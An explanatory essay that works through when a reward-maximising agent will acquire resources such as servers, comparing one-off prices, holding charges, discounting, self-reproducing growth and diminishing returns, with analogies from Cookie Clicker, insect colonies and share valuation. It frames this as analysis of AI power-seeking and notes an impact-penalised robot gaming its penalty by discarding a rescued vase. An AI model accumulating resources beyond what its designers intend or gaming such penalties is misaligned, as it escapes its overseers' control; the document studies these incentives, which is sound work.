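The limit on wear and discounting also depends on the price. With an endless horizon, the agent buys if the share of value lost per step from all causes, 1 − γ*q*(1 − δ), is no more than *b*/*c*. For the server, that limit is 2.5 per cent at a price of 20 but only 0.05 per cent at a price of 1,000. At the higher price, a server that wears out at 1 per cent per step is far over the limit. If the benefit fades, the claim can fail even for an agent that doesn't discount. For example, savings of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on never total more than 1, so they can't justify a price of 20.

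The claim holds however high the price if the agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless run, one of the standard objectives in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A single deduction of a million, spread over infinitely many steps, does not lower the average, while the server raises it by 0.5. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that when the discount factor is 1, temporary rewards do not affect which policies (rules that determine what the agent does in each situation) are optimal, because the average matters most.

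An agent that maximizes only its long-run average reward ignores temporary rewards. It is therefore indifferent between buying the server today and buying it after a million steps, since both give the same average, and it is also indifferent to wasting 1,000 units along the way. For this reason, researchers also study Blackwell optimal policies, which remain optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. A Blackwell optimal agent would pay a high price for the server but would not delay the purchase or waste anything.

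Turner and colleagues conjecture that when the discount factor is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad objects that they give no extended argument for this, and that their theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The server calculation supplies one step of such an argument, since a one-off cost stops being a reason to turn down a lasting benefit as the discount factor approaches 1. But the calculation assumes a benefit of 0.5 per step, and Thorstad disputes whether most goals would give an agent such a benefit, or a reason to take the resource from somebody else.

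### Charging once or charging for keeping

Suppose the designer replaces the one-off price with a holding charge, *h*, for each step. The net benefit is then *b* − *h* per step, worth (*b* − *h*)*A* over the horizon. Since *A* is always positive, the agent gains if *b* is greater than *h* and loses if it is smaller, whatever its horizon or discount factor. For example, a charge of 0.6 per step deters the agent whether it counts 30 steps or a million, while a charge of 0.4 doesn't deter it in either case.

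The designer needs to know both the benefit and the horizon to set a one-off price that deters buying, but only the benefit to set a holding charge that does. Underestimating the benefit even slightly can still leave the agent a reason to buy. If the server saves 0.50 per step and the designer sets the charge at 0.49, the agent gains 0.01 per step by buying. Adding a one-off price of 20 would then deter the purchase only while the agent's horizon is shorter than 2,000 steps.

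The length of the horizon is irrelevant only if the benefit is steady. Suppose the server saves nothing during 50 steps of installation and 0.5 per step afterwards, with a holding charge of 0.3 per step throughout. The agent first loses 15 and then gains 0.2 per step, so without discounting it needs a horizon of 125 steps to break even. The early charges work like a purchase price, which the later gains outweigh if the horizon is long enough.

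A one-off price is equivalent to a rent. Paying a rent of ρ at every step for ever costs ρ/(1−γ) in present value, which equals the price *c* when

ρ = *c*(1 − γ).

For the server priced at 20, the rent per step is 2 at a discount factor of 0.9, 0.2 at 0.99 and 0.02 at 0.999. The agent buys if the rent is less than the 0.5 it saves per step. The rent shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1, so a price of 20 deters an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 but is trivial for one at 0.999. To set the rent at 0.6 for the agent at 0.999, the designer would have to raise the price to 600. For an agent with a fixed horizon and no discounting, the equivalent rent is *c*/*n*, or 0.02 per step over 1,000 steps.

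Economists use the same conversion to work out what it costs a firm to use a machine. *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment* compares leaving money in the bank with buying a machine, renting it out and reselling it. If prices stay constant and there are no taxes, the two choices earn the same return when the rent is (*r* + δ) times the purchase price, where *r* is the interest rate and δ is the rate of wear. For the server, the rent for a full unit of capacity is *c*(1 − γ(1 − δ)). With a discount factor of 0.99 and wear of 1 per cent, this is about 0.4 per step, twice what it would be without wear. For an agent that does not discount, the interest part of the rent disappears, but wear still makes the rent 0.2 per step.

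The two kinds of charge also lead the agent to act differently after the purchase. It cannot recover a one-off price once it has paid, so it has no reason to give up the server while the server still saves anything. It keeps the server even if traffic collapses and the saving falls from 0.5 to 0.005 per step. Under a holding charge of 0.3, it would get rid of the server as soon as the saving fell below 0.3, provided that disposal was free and it did not expect the traffic to return.

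Researchers who penalise agents for side effects face a similar choice. In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli penalise an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals. One version compares the agent's situation with what it would have been if the agent had never acted, so the penalty recurs for as long as the change lasts. In their example, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal might collect the reward and then throw the vase away to stop the penalty. Their preferred version compares each action with doing nothing at that step, which avoids penalising the same action repeatedly and removes the reason to undo it.

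*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that undoing an action may be desirable or undesirable, depending on the case. A designer who wants an agent to hold few servers would probably want it to give up idle ones. The same incentive could lead it to delete stored data that other people rely on.

### Small and large outlays

An agent often has to choose between purchases of different sizes. Suppose it can earn a reward of 1 per step for free, pay 20 to earn 1.5 per step, or pay 200 to earn 3 per step. It chooses once, at the start, and does not discount future rewards. The table shows the total reward minus the price.

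| Horizon in steps | Pay nothing | Pay 20 | Pay 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 | −140 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | −80 |
| 80 | 80 | 100 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 130 | 100 |
| 120 | 120 | 160 | 160 |
| 200 | 200 | 280 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,480 | 2,800 |

The agent should pay nothing if its horizon is below 40 steps, 20 if it is between 40 and 120, and 200 if it is longer. At each threshold, the extra income equals the extra price. Going from 20 to 200 costs another 180 and brings in another 1.5 per step, so it takes 120 steps to break even.

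A longer horizon never moves the agent towards a purchase with a lower income per step, because each extra step adds more to the return from the option that earns more. Some options are not the best at any horizon. For example, if the agent could also pay 100 to earn 2 per step, one of the other options would always be better. Raising all the prices by the same factor lengthens the horizons at which the best option changes by that factor. At ten times the price, the changes come at 400 and 1,200 steps.

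Forbidding a small purchase can lead the agent to make a larger one. Suppose the designer forbids the purchase at 20, leaving the agent to choose between paying nothing and paying 200. These two options are equal at 100 steps, so an agent with a horizon of 110 now makes the large purchase instead of the small one it would otherwise have chosen. The same happens if the designer raises only the price of the small purchase from 20 to 50, because that purchase then never comes out ahead of both alternatives.

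With an infinite horizon and a constant discount factor, the effective horizon replaces the number of steps. The agent starts to pay 20 once the discount factor reaches 0.975, and 200 once it reaches about 0.9917. At 0.99, its effective horizon is 100 steps, so it makes the small purchase but not the large one, even if it runs for a million steps.

The Blackwell threshold is the discount factor above which the best policy no longer changes. For this menu it is about 0.9917. Every problem with a finite number of situations and actions has such a threshold, but it can be very close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues cite specially constructed problems with chance events in which the effective horizon at the threshold roughly doubles with every three states added, so with 60 states it could be about a million steps. An agent that behaves the same way at discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 may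 therefore still choose differently at 0.9999.

Keeping the agent's horizon short would prevent the large purchase, but anyone who cares about the longer run would lose out. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) examines this mismatch in horizons for agents that must stop when their resources run out. It shows that a short horizon can favour risky actions in that setting, and estimates how many steps a designer would have to add before a safer action became the best. In the menu, an agent that looks 60 steps ahead pays 20 and earns 1,480 over 1,000 steps. The larger purchase would have earned its operator 2,800, so the short horizon loses the operator 1,320, more than six times the price the agent avoided paying.

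## Resources that bring in more resources

A server that also helps the agent get more servers is worth more than its own savings. How much more depends on how the later servers are priced. The agent might buy them with the resource itself, as a firm buys machines with the money its machines earn. Or the designer might deduct the price from the agent's reward, either for every server or only for the first. The break-even price differs greatly between these arrangements, even at the same growth rate.

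### Paying in the resource itself

Cookie Clicker is an online game in which the player makes cookies and spends them on items that produce more cookies every second. In *Cookie Clicker*, Demaine, Ito and colleagues (2018) worked out how to play the game optimally. In the simplest version, the player starts with no cookies, earns *G* per second, and wants to reach *M* cookies as soon as possible. The player can buy any number of identical items, each of which costs *y* cookies and permanently adds *x* cookies per second to their income. Buying carries no score penalty, so its only drawback is the time it takes to earn back the cookies spent.

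The agent should buy an item if and only if

*M*/*y* ≥ 1 + *G*/*x*.

To prove this, compare waiting with buying one item and then waiting. Waiting takes *M*/*G* seconds. An agent that buys first needs *y*/*G* seconds to save up the price and then *M*/(*G* + *x*) seconds to reach the target at its higher income. Buying is at least as quick if

*y*/*G* + *M*/(*G* + *x*) ≤ *M*/*G*.

Subtracting *M*/(*G* + *x*) from both sides gives *y*/*G* ≤ *Mx*/[*G*(*G* + *x*)]. Multiplying by *G*(*G* + *x*) and dividing by *xy* then gives the rule.

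Whenever the inequality holds, buying one item is at least as good as buying none. When it fails, waiting is quicker than buying, even if the item would be the first of a series. Demaine and colleagues show this by working backwards. If the inequality fails at the agent's present income, it also fails at every higher income, because *G*/*x* is larger. In any plan that buys several items and then waits, the agent's income is at least *G* by the time of the last purchase, so it would reach the target sooner if it skipped that item. The same argument removes each earlier purchase in turn, so the quickest plan is to wait from the start.

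Suppose the agent earns 1 cookie per second, an item costs 10 cookies and adds 1 per second, and the target is 100. Then *M*/*y* is 10 and 1 + *G*/*x* is 2, so the agent should buy. Each purchase raises 1 + *G*/*x* by 1, until it equals *M*/*y* at an income of 9 cookies per second. The table shows how long the agent takes to reach the target, depending on how many items it buys.

| Items bought | Final income | Seconds spent buying | Seconds spent waiting | Total |
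|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 4 | 18.3 | 25 | 43.3 |
| 5 | 6 | 22.8 | 16.7 | 39.5 |
| 8 | 9 | 27.2 | 11.1 | 38.3 |
| 9 | 10 | 28.3 | 10 | 38.3 |
| 20 | 21 | 36.0 | 4.8 | 40.7 |

The best plans take about 38 seconds, compared with 100 for waiting. Most of the improvement comes from the first three items, and an agent that buys 20 loses less than three seconds. An agent could therefore do very well in this game with only a rough sense of when to stop buying.

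Rearranging the rule gives the highest price worth paying, *Mx*/(*G* + *x*). This maximum is proportional to the target, much as the server's break-even price is proportional to the horizon when the agent does not discount. At the start of the example the maximum is 50, so a price of 60 would deter the agent. With a target of 1,000 the maximum would be 500, and the agent would still buy at 60.

If the price and the target both rise tenfold, *M*/*y* stays the same, and so does every decision. The agent makes the same eight or nine purchases at a price of 100 as it did at 10, and each stage takes ten times as long. It finishes in 383 seconds, whereas waiting would take 1,000.

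At the original price, a larger target adds little time. An agent that wants 100,000 cookies would need nearly 28 hours if it only waited, but it can finish in 108 seconds by buying about 10,000 items. Demaine and colleagues give an approximate formula for the total time, (*y*/*x*)(ln(*M*/*y*) + 1), which grows only with the logarithm of the target. Here it gives 102 seconds, which is slightly too low.

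The price has even less influence if the agent wants to reach a certain income rather than a certain stock of cookies. To get from 1 cookie per second to 10, it has to buy nine items whatever they cost. This takes 28 seconds if each item costs 10 cookies, and 283 seconds if each costs 100.

### When the agent stops buying

As with the server, delaying a purchase only loses income, so an agent that is going to buy another item should do so as soon as it has enough cookies. The best plan therefore has a buying phase followed by a waiting phase, in which the agent buys nothing.

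For large targets, the waiting phase lasts about *y*/*x* seconds, which is the time an item takes to earn back its price. In the example this is 10 seconds, whether the target is 100 or 100,000. With the larger target, the agent buys for the first 98 seconds and waits for the last 10. Someone who watched only the first 90 seconds would see the agent spend everything it made on items, and could easily conclude that it valued items for their own sake.

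The same pattern appears when the agent wants as many cookies as possible by a fixed deadline. Each item earns back the cookies spent on it if at least *y*/*x* seconds remain, so the agent should buy items until *y*/*x* seconds remain and then save.

Biologists know this pattern from insect colonies that live for one season. A colony can raise workers, which help it grow, or future queens and males, which carry its genes into the next year. In the classical model by Macevicz and Oster, the colony does best to raise only workers at first and then switch abruptly to raising only queens and males. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues, 2007) applies the model to a bee species with about 50 foraging days in a season. Each worker can provide for 0.15 offspring a day and has a 95 per cent chance of surviving to the next day. At those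 rates, a new worker needs eight days, on average, to replace the queen or male that the colony could have raised instead. The colony should therefore switch about eight days before the season ends. A longer season would extend the growth phase but leave those last eight days unchanged.

Real colonies of this bee switch gradually. Mitesser and colleagues found that moderate variation in season length makes the best switch earlier but not gradual, which counts against the explanation that colonies switch gradually to spread the risk from varying seasons. *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies* cites earlier work in which raising both kinds at once can be best if a colony's productivity is not proportional to its size. In the simple version of Cookie Clicker, every item adds the same income, which is the condition under which the sharp switch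 is optimal.

Language models show some of the same behaviour in a management game. In *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 15 models each ran a simulated football club for 20 in-game years. They could invest in facilities and young players, which take years to pay off. Models that scored higher tended to cut back on these investments as the end approached. The rank correlation between late investment and score was −0.58, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. Models that left more cash idle also tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.50), partly because the scoring rules count cash above three times the annual wage bill at only 30 per cent of its value. Both correlations come from just 15 models, although they were negative in all three simulated worlds.

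Models did worse in a trading game with more bargaining. In *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026), players spend resources at auction on colonies and technologies that produce more resources in later turns. Only the value of a player's holdings at the game's fixed end counts, so players have to weigh an asset's future yield against the resources they give up for it now. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, usually made valid moves but misjudged what resources were worth and planned their long-term investments poorly.

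### Rising prices and a choice of items

In the real Cookie Clicker, each purchase makes the next item of the same kind 15 per cent more expensive. This limits buying far more than a high fixed price does. With a first price of 10 and a target of 100,000, the agent buys 40 items, compared with about 10,000 at a fixed price. Raising the target to a million adds only 14 more items, compared with about 90,000 at a fixed price.

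The game also offers several kinds of item, and the one that adds the most income per cookie is not always the best buy. Demaine and colleagues give an example with a target of 10,000 cookies and a starting income of 1 per second. A small item costs 10 and adds 1 to income, while a large one costs 9,999 and adds 10,000, and the price of each doubles with every purchase. The large item adds about ten times as much income per cookie, but the agent would need 9,999 seconds to save for it. If it buys seven small items instead, it can reach the target in 1,480 seconds.

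Demaine and colleagues compare items using an efficiency score, *y*/*G* + *y*/*x*, where lower is better. It adds the time needed to save up for an item to the time the item takes to earn back its price. Suppose a small machine costs 10 and adds 1 per second, while a large one costs 80 and adds 10. At an income of 1, the scores are 20 and 88, so the small machine should come first. At an income of 100, they are 10.1 and 8.8, so the large one should. A high price may therefore only delay a purchase until smaller ones have made it affordable, and a designer who sees an agent pass over the large machine at a low income cannot assume that the agent will keep doing so.

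Dividing both sides of the original rule, *M* ≥ *y* + *yG*/*x*, by *G* shows that the agent should buy whenever its wait without the item, *M*/*G*, is at least as long as the item's score.

Finding the best order of purchases can be very hard when there are many kinds of item with rising prices. But Demaine and colleagues prove that, with two kinds of item and a large enough target, always buying the item with the lowest score reaches the target in close to the shortest possible time. An agent could therefore build up its income efficiently by comparing a few numbers before each purchase, without planning the whole sequence.

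### Charging reward for every unit

In the server example, the designer deducts 20 units of reward for every server the agent acquires, and each server saves 0.5 per step. Suppose each server also gives the agent a 5 per cent chance at every step of being able to add another, so the growth rate *g* is 0.05. Unlike a player with no cookies, the agent never has to save up reward first, because a deduction can take its reward below zero.

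Let *V*(*n*) be the value of a server with *n* steps left, before subtracting its price. Without discounting,

*V*(*n*) = *b* + *V*(*n* − 1) + *g* × max(0, *V*(*n* − 1) − *c*),

with *V*(0) = 0. The first term is the saving at the present step. The next is the value of the same server over the remaining steps. The last is the expected gain from adding another server, which would start work one step later. It is never negative because the agent can decline to add one.

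As long as *V*(*n* − 1) is no more than *c*, the last term is zero and *V*(*n*) is *bn*. It reaches the price of 20 at 40 steps, as it would without growth. The break-even horizon is still *c*/*b*, however large *g* is.

Being able to add more servers later does not make the first purchase any easier to justify, because every later server has fewer steps left than the first. If the agent has only 40 steps left when it buys the first server, any later server will have at most 39 steps in which to save 20 units, which is too few. The agent would add it at a loss, so the option to add it is worth nothing.

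It makes a great difference once the horizon is longer than 40 steps. Let *S*(*n*) be the surplus, *V*(*n*) − *c*. Subtracting *c* from both sides of the equation gives

*S*(*n*) = *b* + (1 + *g*) *S*(*n* − 1),

starting from *S*(40) = 0. Each step multiplies the previous surplus by 1.05 and adds another 0.5, so

*S*(*n*) = *b*[(1 + *g*)^(*n* − *c*/*b*) − 1]/*g*.

At 100 steps, the surplus is 10 × (1.05^60 − 1), or about 177. Without growth it would be 30. On average, the agent ends up with about 18 servers and pays about 356 in charges. It stops adding servers when 40 steps remain, as the Cookie Clicker player stops buying items near the end.

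The designer would therefore get no warning from a test over a short horizon. With 35 steps to go, agents refuse the server whether the growth rate is zero or 5 per cent. With 200 steps to go, both agents buy it, but the one with zero growth comes out 80 ahead and the one with 5 per cent growth comes out about 24,600 ahead.

The break-even horizon is shorter if later servers cost less than the first. Suppose the first costs 20 and each later one costs 10. A later server is worth adding when more than 20 steps remain, and the value of the first reaches 20 after 35 steps instead of 40. More productive later servers would also make the first easier to justify.

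### Charging only for the first unit

If later servers are free, growth starts to add value immediately. Later servers might be free because the designer deducts reward only when the agent buys a server from outside, not when it builds one, or because the resource is a program the agent can copy. Bostrom's self-reproducing space probe is an extreme case.

The agent now accepts every chance to add a server, so the expected number of servers grows by a factor of 1 + *g* at each step. Adding up their savings gives

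*b*[1 + (1 + *g*) + (1 + *g*)² + … + (1 + *g*)^(*n* − 1)] = *b*[(1 + *g*)^*n* − 1]/*g*.

With *g* at 0.05, this is 10 × (1.05^*n* − 1). It passes 20 when 1.05^*n* passes 3, so the first server makes up for its price in 23 steps rather than 40. The table gives the net gain from buying the first server at a price of 20.

| Horizon in steps | No growth | Growth of 5 per cent, every server charged | Growth of 5 per cent, only the first charged |
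|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −10 | −10 | −3.5 |
| 30 | −5 | −5 | 13.2 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 40.4 |
| 60 | 10 | 16.5 | 157 |
| 100 | 30 | 177 | 1,285 |
| 200 | 80 | 24,553 | 172,896 |

Over 30 steps, the agent buys servers if only the first carries a charge, but not if every server does. Over 200 steps, it buys under both schemes, though charging for the later servers cuts its gain to about a seventh. This is because the agent in effect loses 40 steps of growth at 5% per step, and 1.05^40 is about 7. Those 40 steps exceed the whole 30-step horizon but are only a fifth of the 200-step one.

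Raising the price of the first server does little to discourage the agent from acquiring servers when the others are free. The next table shows how many steps the agent needs to earn back various prices.

| Price of the first server | No growth | Growth of 1 per cent | Growth of 5 per cent | Growth of 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 34 | 23 | 17 |
| 200 | 400 | 162 | 63 | 39 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 374 | 109 | 63 |
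| 20,000 | 40,000 | 603 | 156 | 88 |

Without growth, multiplying the price by ten multiplies the payback time by ten. With free growth of 5 per cent per step, it adds only about 47 steps, the time in which the number of servers grows tenfold. Raising the price from 20 to 2,000 therefore deters only agents with a horizon below 109 steps, compared with 4,000 steps without growth. If the designer charges 2,000 for every server, including those gained through growth, the threshold is 4,000 steps at any growth rate.

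### Growth against discounting

Discounting works against growth. Suppose again that only the first server costs anything. After *k* steps there are on average (1 + *g*)^*k* servers, and each unit of reward has a weight of γ^*k*, so each step's contribution is γ(1 + *g*) times the one before. If this factor is below 1, an endless horizon gives a break-even price of

*c\** = *b*/[1 − γ(1 + *g*)].

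If the factor is 1 or more, the contributions never shrink and their sum grows without limit. Any finite price is then worth paying over a long enough horizon, even for an agent that discounts future returns.

For a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold growth rate is about 1.01 per cent per step. The break-even price rises steeply as the growth rate approaches this threshold.

| Growth rate per step | Break-even price of the first server, endless horizon, γ = 0.99 |
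|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 per cent | 99 |
| 0.9 per cent | 459 |
| 1 per cent | 5,000 |
| 1.01 per cent | 500,000 |
| 1.02 per cent | no limit |

No designer could measure the growth rates in the lower half of this table precisely enough to set the right price. A price of 1,000 would be more than twice what is needed at a growth rate of 0.9 per cent, but only a fifth of what is needed at 1 per cent.

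When growth exactly offsets discounting, each step adds 0.5 to the value of the purchase, just as it would with no discounting and no reproduction. The agent then needs 4,000 steps to recover a price of 2,000. At 5 per cent growth, it needs only 131, although with the same discount factor it would never pay more than 50 for a server that did not reproduce. A discount factor of 0.9 offers more protection, because growth must then reach about 11 per cent per step to offset discounting. At 5 per cent growth, the first server is then worth about 9, so a price of 20 still deters the agent.

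Charging for every server changes this result. With an endless horizon, the surplus from the first purchase is then

[*b* − *c*(1 − γ)]/[1 − γ(1 + *g*)],

as long as the numerator is positive and γ(1 + *g*) is below 1. The quantity *c*(1 − γ) is the rent equivalent to the price. If the server saves more than this rent, growth enlarges the surplus. With a discount factor of 0.99 and growth of 0.5 per cent, for example, the surplus on a server priced at 20 rises from 30 to about 59. If the server saves less than the rent, the agent declines, and growth cannot help because each additional server would also lose money. A charge above 50 on every server therefore deters an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 at any growth rate, whereas above 1.01 per cent no charge on the first server alone would be enough.

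Investors use almost the same formula to value shares. The version in OpenStax's *11.2 Dividend Discount Models (DDMs)* divides next year's dividend by *r* − *g*, where *r* is the return the investor requires and *g* is the dividend's growth rate. Substituting γ = 1/(1 + *r*) into the server formula gives *b*(1 + *r*)/(*r* − *g*). The extra factor of 1 + *r* appears because the server's first saving comes immediately, while the first dividend is a year away. A share that has just paid 5 dollars, with dividends growing at 4 per cent and a required return of 8 per cent, is worth 130 dollars. If dividends grew at 7 per cent instead, the share would be worth 535 dollars.

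OpenStax notes that when *g* is greater than *r*, the formula gives a negative price, which is meaningless. This could mislead a designer who put the server's figures into a spreadsheet. With a discount factor of 0.99 and growth of 2 per cent, the formula gives a break-even price of −51, which implies that the agent would refuse the server even for free, when the savings actually add up without limit.

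The formula takes its name from the economist Myron Gordon. In *Dividends, Earnings, and Stock Prices* (Gordon, 1959), a firm grows by keeping back part of its earnings and investing them, so its shareholders receive smaller dividends in the meantime. Suppose a firm earns 10 dollars a share and investors require a return of 8 per cent. If it pays out everything and does not grow, a share is worth 125 dollars. If it keeps back 40 per cent and earns 10 per cent on what it invests, dividends start at 6 dollars and grow by 4 per cent a year, and the share is worth 150 dollars. If it earns only 6 per cent on its investments, the share is worth about 107 dollars, less than if the firm had not grown. At 8 per cent, reinvestment does not change the share's value. As with a charge on every server, growth adds value only when each further investment returns more than it costs.

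If the discount factor stands for a chance that the run will end, the claim that no finite price deters the agent depends on rare outcomes. *The St. Petersburg Paradox and Capital Asset Pricing* (Eisdorfer and Giaccotto, 2014) explains how the economist David Durand compared shares with growing dividends to a coin game. In the original game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2 dollars if the first heads comes on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected payoff is infinite, but people typically pay between 2 and 25 dollars to play. In Durand's version, the game pays a growing dividend after every toss until heads comes up, and he showed that its expected payoff equals the value of the share. This value is infinite when the dividend grows at least as fast as the chance of still being in the game shrinks.

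Suppose the agent's run has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, free servers multiply at 2 per cent per step, and there is no other discounting. The expected saving is infinite, so an ideal maximiser would pay a million units of reward for the first server. Even if the servers multiply at exactly that rate, the agent would need 536 steps to recover the price, and the run has less than a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting that long. The agent would almost certainly lose nearly all of the million. A trained agent might never have encountered such a long run in training, and would then have no experience of the outcomes that justify the price.

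Eisdorfer and Giaccotto also consider constant growth for ever unrealistic, because a firm's success attracts competitors. They let the growth rate drift back towards a long-run average and find that this average largely determines the share's value, while a high initial growth rate matters much less. The server example is similar. With a discount factor of 0.99 and free growth of 5 per cent that stops after 50 steps, the first server is worth about 422. That is more than eight times its value without growth, but a price of 500 would deter the agent however long it ran.

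## Diminishing returns, bounded goals and other limits

An agent with a long horizon may still limit its purchases if growth levels off. A more common reason for limiting them is that each additional server is less useful than the one before.

### How many units to buy

The extra benefit per step from one more unit is its marginal benefit. An agent stops buying when

*A* × marginal benefit = *c*.

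Suppose *x* servers together save 2 ln(1 + *x*) per step, where ln is the natural logarithm. The first server then saves about 1.39 per step, the tenth 0.19 and the hundredth 0.02. The marginal benefit is 2/(1 + *x*), and putting this into the condition gives

*x* = 2*A*/*c* − 1.

At a price of 20, the agent buys no servers when *A* is 10, 9 servers when *A* is 100, and 99 when *A* is 1,000. The table compares this with two other patterns. In one, every server saves 0.5 per step and the seller has 500. In the other, the first ten servers save 0.5 each per step and any others save nothing, because no users are left waiting.

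| Present-value factor | Constant benefit | Diminishing benefit | Nothing after the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 500 | 9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 99 | 10 |

The agent buys every available server or none when each one brings the same benefit. If the benefit diminishes, the agent buys more servers as its horizon gets longer, but each one adds less than the last. Going from 9 servers to 99 only doubles the saving, from 4.6 to 9.2 per step.

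A price that doesn't stop an agent from buying servers can still limit how many it buys. When *A* is 1,000, the first server is worth 1,386 to the agent and the second 811, so at a price of 1,000 the agent buys exactly one. To limit this agent to nine servers, a designer would need a price of 200, ten times the price that sets the same limit when *A* is 100. Alternatively, the designer could charge more for each additional server.

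How fast the quantity grows depends on how fast the benefit diminishes. If *x* servers save 2√*x* per step, the agent buys 25 at a factor of 100 and 2,500 at a factor of 1,000. This curve and the logarithm both flatten out, and a designer who measured the savings from only a few servers might not be able to tell them apart.

If an eleventh server adds no benefit, the agent won't buy one at any positive price, however far ahead it looks. But few resources become completely useless beyond a certain number. Suppose each of the ten servers is down 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others. At least one is then down on about 18 per cent of steps, so a spare saves about 0.09 per step and recovers its price of 20 after roughly 220 steps. An agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead therefore buys a spare, while one that looks 100 steps ahead stops at ten servers.

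### When the reward has a ceiling

Some tasks give a fixed reward, however long they take. Suppose an episode contains one task, which gives a reward of 50 if the agent succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent's expected reward is between 0 and 50 whatever tools it has, so tools that only improve its odds of success are worth at most 50 in total. A total price of 51 therefore deters the agent from acquiring them, whether the episode lasts 100 steps or a million. The limit is lower if the agent would often succeed without them.

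The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and keeps checking that it has them. If success is worth 50 and the agent is 99.9 per cent sure of it, all further checks together are worth at most 0.05.

A longer episode can even lower the limit. If the reward comes at the end and the discount factor is 0.99, a reward of 50 that is 200 steps away is worth only 6.7 now, so the agent would not give up more than that for any improvement in its chances. A longer episode can also reduce how much a tool improves the odds, as it did for the tool that halved the rate of mistakes.

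The ceiling applies to each task separately, so an agent that keeps its tools and takes ten such tasks into account could pay up to 500 for the tools.

A resource that prevents losses can be worth more than the reward for the task. Suppose the task has a reward of 50 and takes 1,000 steps, and the agent loses 0.5 per step while its users wait. Even if the agent is certain to succeed, it ends with 50 − 500 = −450. A server that removed the waiting would be worth 500 to the agent, ten times the reward. In an episode twice as long, the server would be worth 1,000.

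This depends on the agent being unable to abandon the task. If it could give up at the start and lose nothing, it would do that rather than end up at −450. Its best result would then be 0 without the server and 50 with it, so it would pay at most 50 for the server. Letting an agent give up without a penalty can therefore reduce what it is willing to spend on resources, though the designer must accept that some tasks will go undone.

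### Delays and limits on growth

A delay before the benefits begin protects only against agents with short horizons. If a server takes 60 steps to install and there is no discounting, the delay reduces its value from 50 to 20 for an agent that looks 100 steps ahead, but only from 500 to 470 for an agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead. The server is worth nothing if the delay is at least as long as the horizon.

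A limit on growth has a much larger effect. Suppose the agent buys one server, and the number of servers then grows by 5 per cent per step at no further charge, up to a maximum of 20. The agent reaches the maximum after about 62 steps, and from then on its servers together save 10 per step. Over 1,000 steps the first server is worth about 9,600. Without the limit it would be worth about 10^22, far more than any price a designer would set.

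Limiting the number of servers does not by itself limit the price the agent will pay, because 20 servers that save 10 per step forever will eventually repay any price. If the agent also applies a discount factor of 0.99, the first server is worth about 663, so the agent will not buy at a price of 700, however long the horizon.

### Agents that can run out of funds

So far, the price could never prevent the agent from acquiring resources, because its reward could fall below zero. But a large enough loss ends the activity of a firm or an animal. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* models an agent that starts with a budget, adds every reward to it and subtracts every loss. The run ends when the budget reaches zero, so the agent cannot lose more than it has, but it also misses everything it would have earned later.

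In the paper's example, an AI assistant has a budget that represents the user's patience. It can ask for more detail, which always earns 1. It can give a moderate answer, which earns 10 with a probability of 90 per cent and loses 20 otherwise. Or it can give a very detailed answer, which earns 10 with a probability of 95 per cent and loses 100 otherwise. The expected rewards are 1, 7 and 4.5, so the assistant gives the moderate answer when the user has plenty of patience.

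Now suppose the budget is 10 and only one reply remains. The assistant can lose at most 10, so the expected rewards become 1, 8 and 9, and it gives the very detailed answer. A larger penalty for the worst outcome would not change this, because the assistant already loses its whole budget in that case. The designer could instead raise the reward for asking for more detail, which never leads to that outcome.

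If many replies remain, a low budget has the opposite effect. The assistant asks for more detail until it has built up some patience, because it would lose all later rewards if the conversation ended early. The paper proves that an agent with a large enough budget maximises expected reward, and that the budget needed for this shrinks as the end approaches. The result for low budgets and long horizons assumes that the safe action improves the chance of survival enough to outweigh what the agent gives up. The paper argues informally that this will usually be true over long horizons, since an agent that survives a bad patch has many steps left to collect rewards.

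The risk of ruin can lead an agent to delay buying a server. Suppose an agent has 25 units, expects to earn 5 per step for the next 1,000 steps, and faces a 10 per cent chance that a bill for 15 will arrive before its next income. If it buys the server now, it will have about 5 left, and the bill would end the run. That risk lowers its expected income by about 500 units, more than the 480 it would gain from the server. By waiting one step, it loses only half a unit. The long horizon makes both the server and survival valuable, so the agent builds up a reserve before buying.

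Near the end of a run, limited funds can make an agent willing to pay more. Suppose a tool gives it a 30 per cent chance of completing a final task worth 50, which it could not complete otherwise. With ample funds, the agent should pay at most 15. With only 5 units left, it loses 5 if it fails, however high the price, and has to bear the full price only if it succeeds. The break-even price then solves

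0.3 × (50 − *c*) = 0.7 × 5,

which gives about 38. Somebody else bears the rest of the loss when the agent fails. A price that the designer tested on a well-funded agent could therefore fail with the same agent when it has almost nothing left to lose.

### Resources for almost any goal

All these calculations assume a known benefit, but the broader worry about AI systems that gather resources concerns agents whose goals nobody has specified in such detail. Benson-Tilsen and Soares try to show that resources are worth acquiring under a very wide range of goals.

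Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region and decides how to split its resources among the regions. Resources make more actions available, and some actions produce further resources. The agent gives each region a utility, a number that measures how good the region's state is by the agent's standards, and picks the plan with the highest total.

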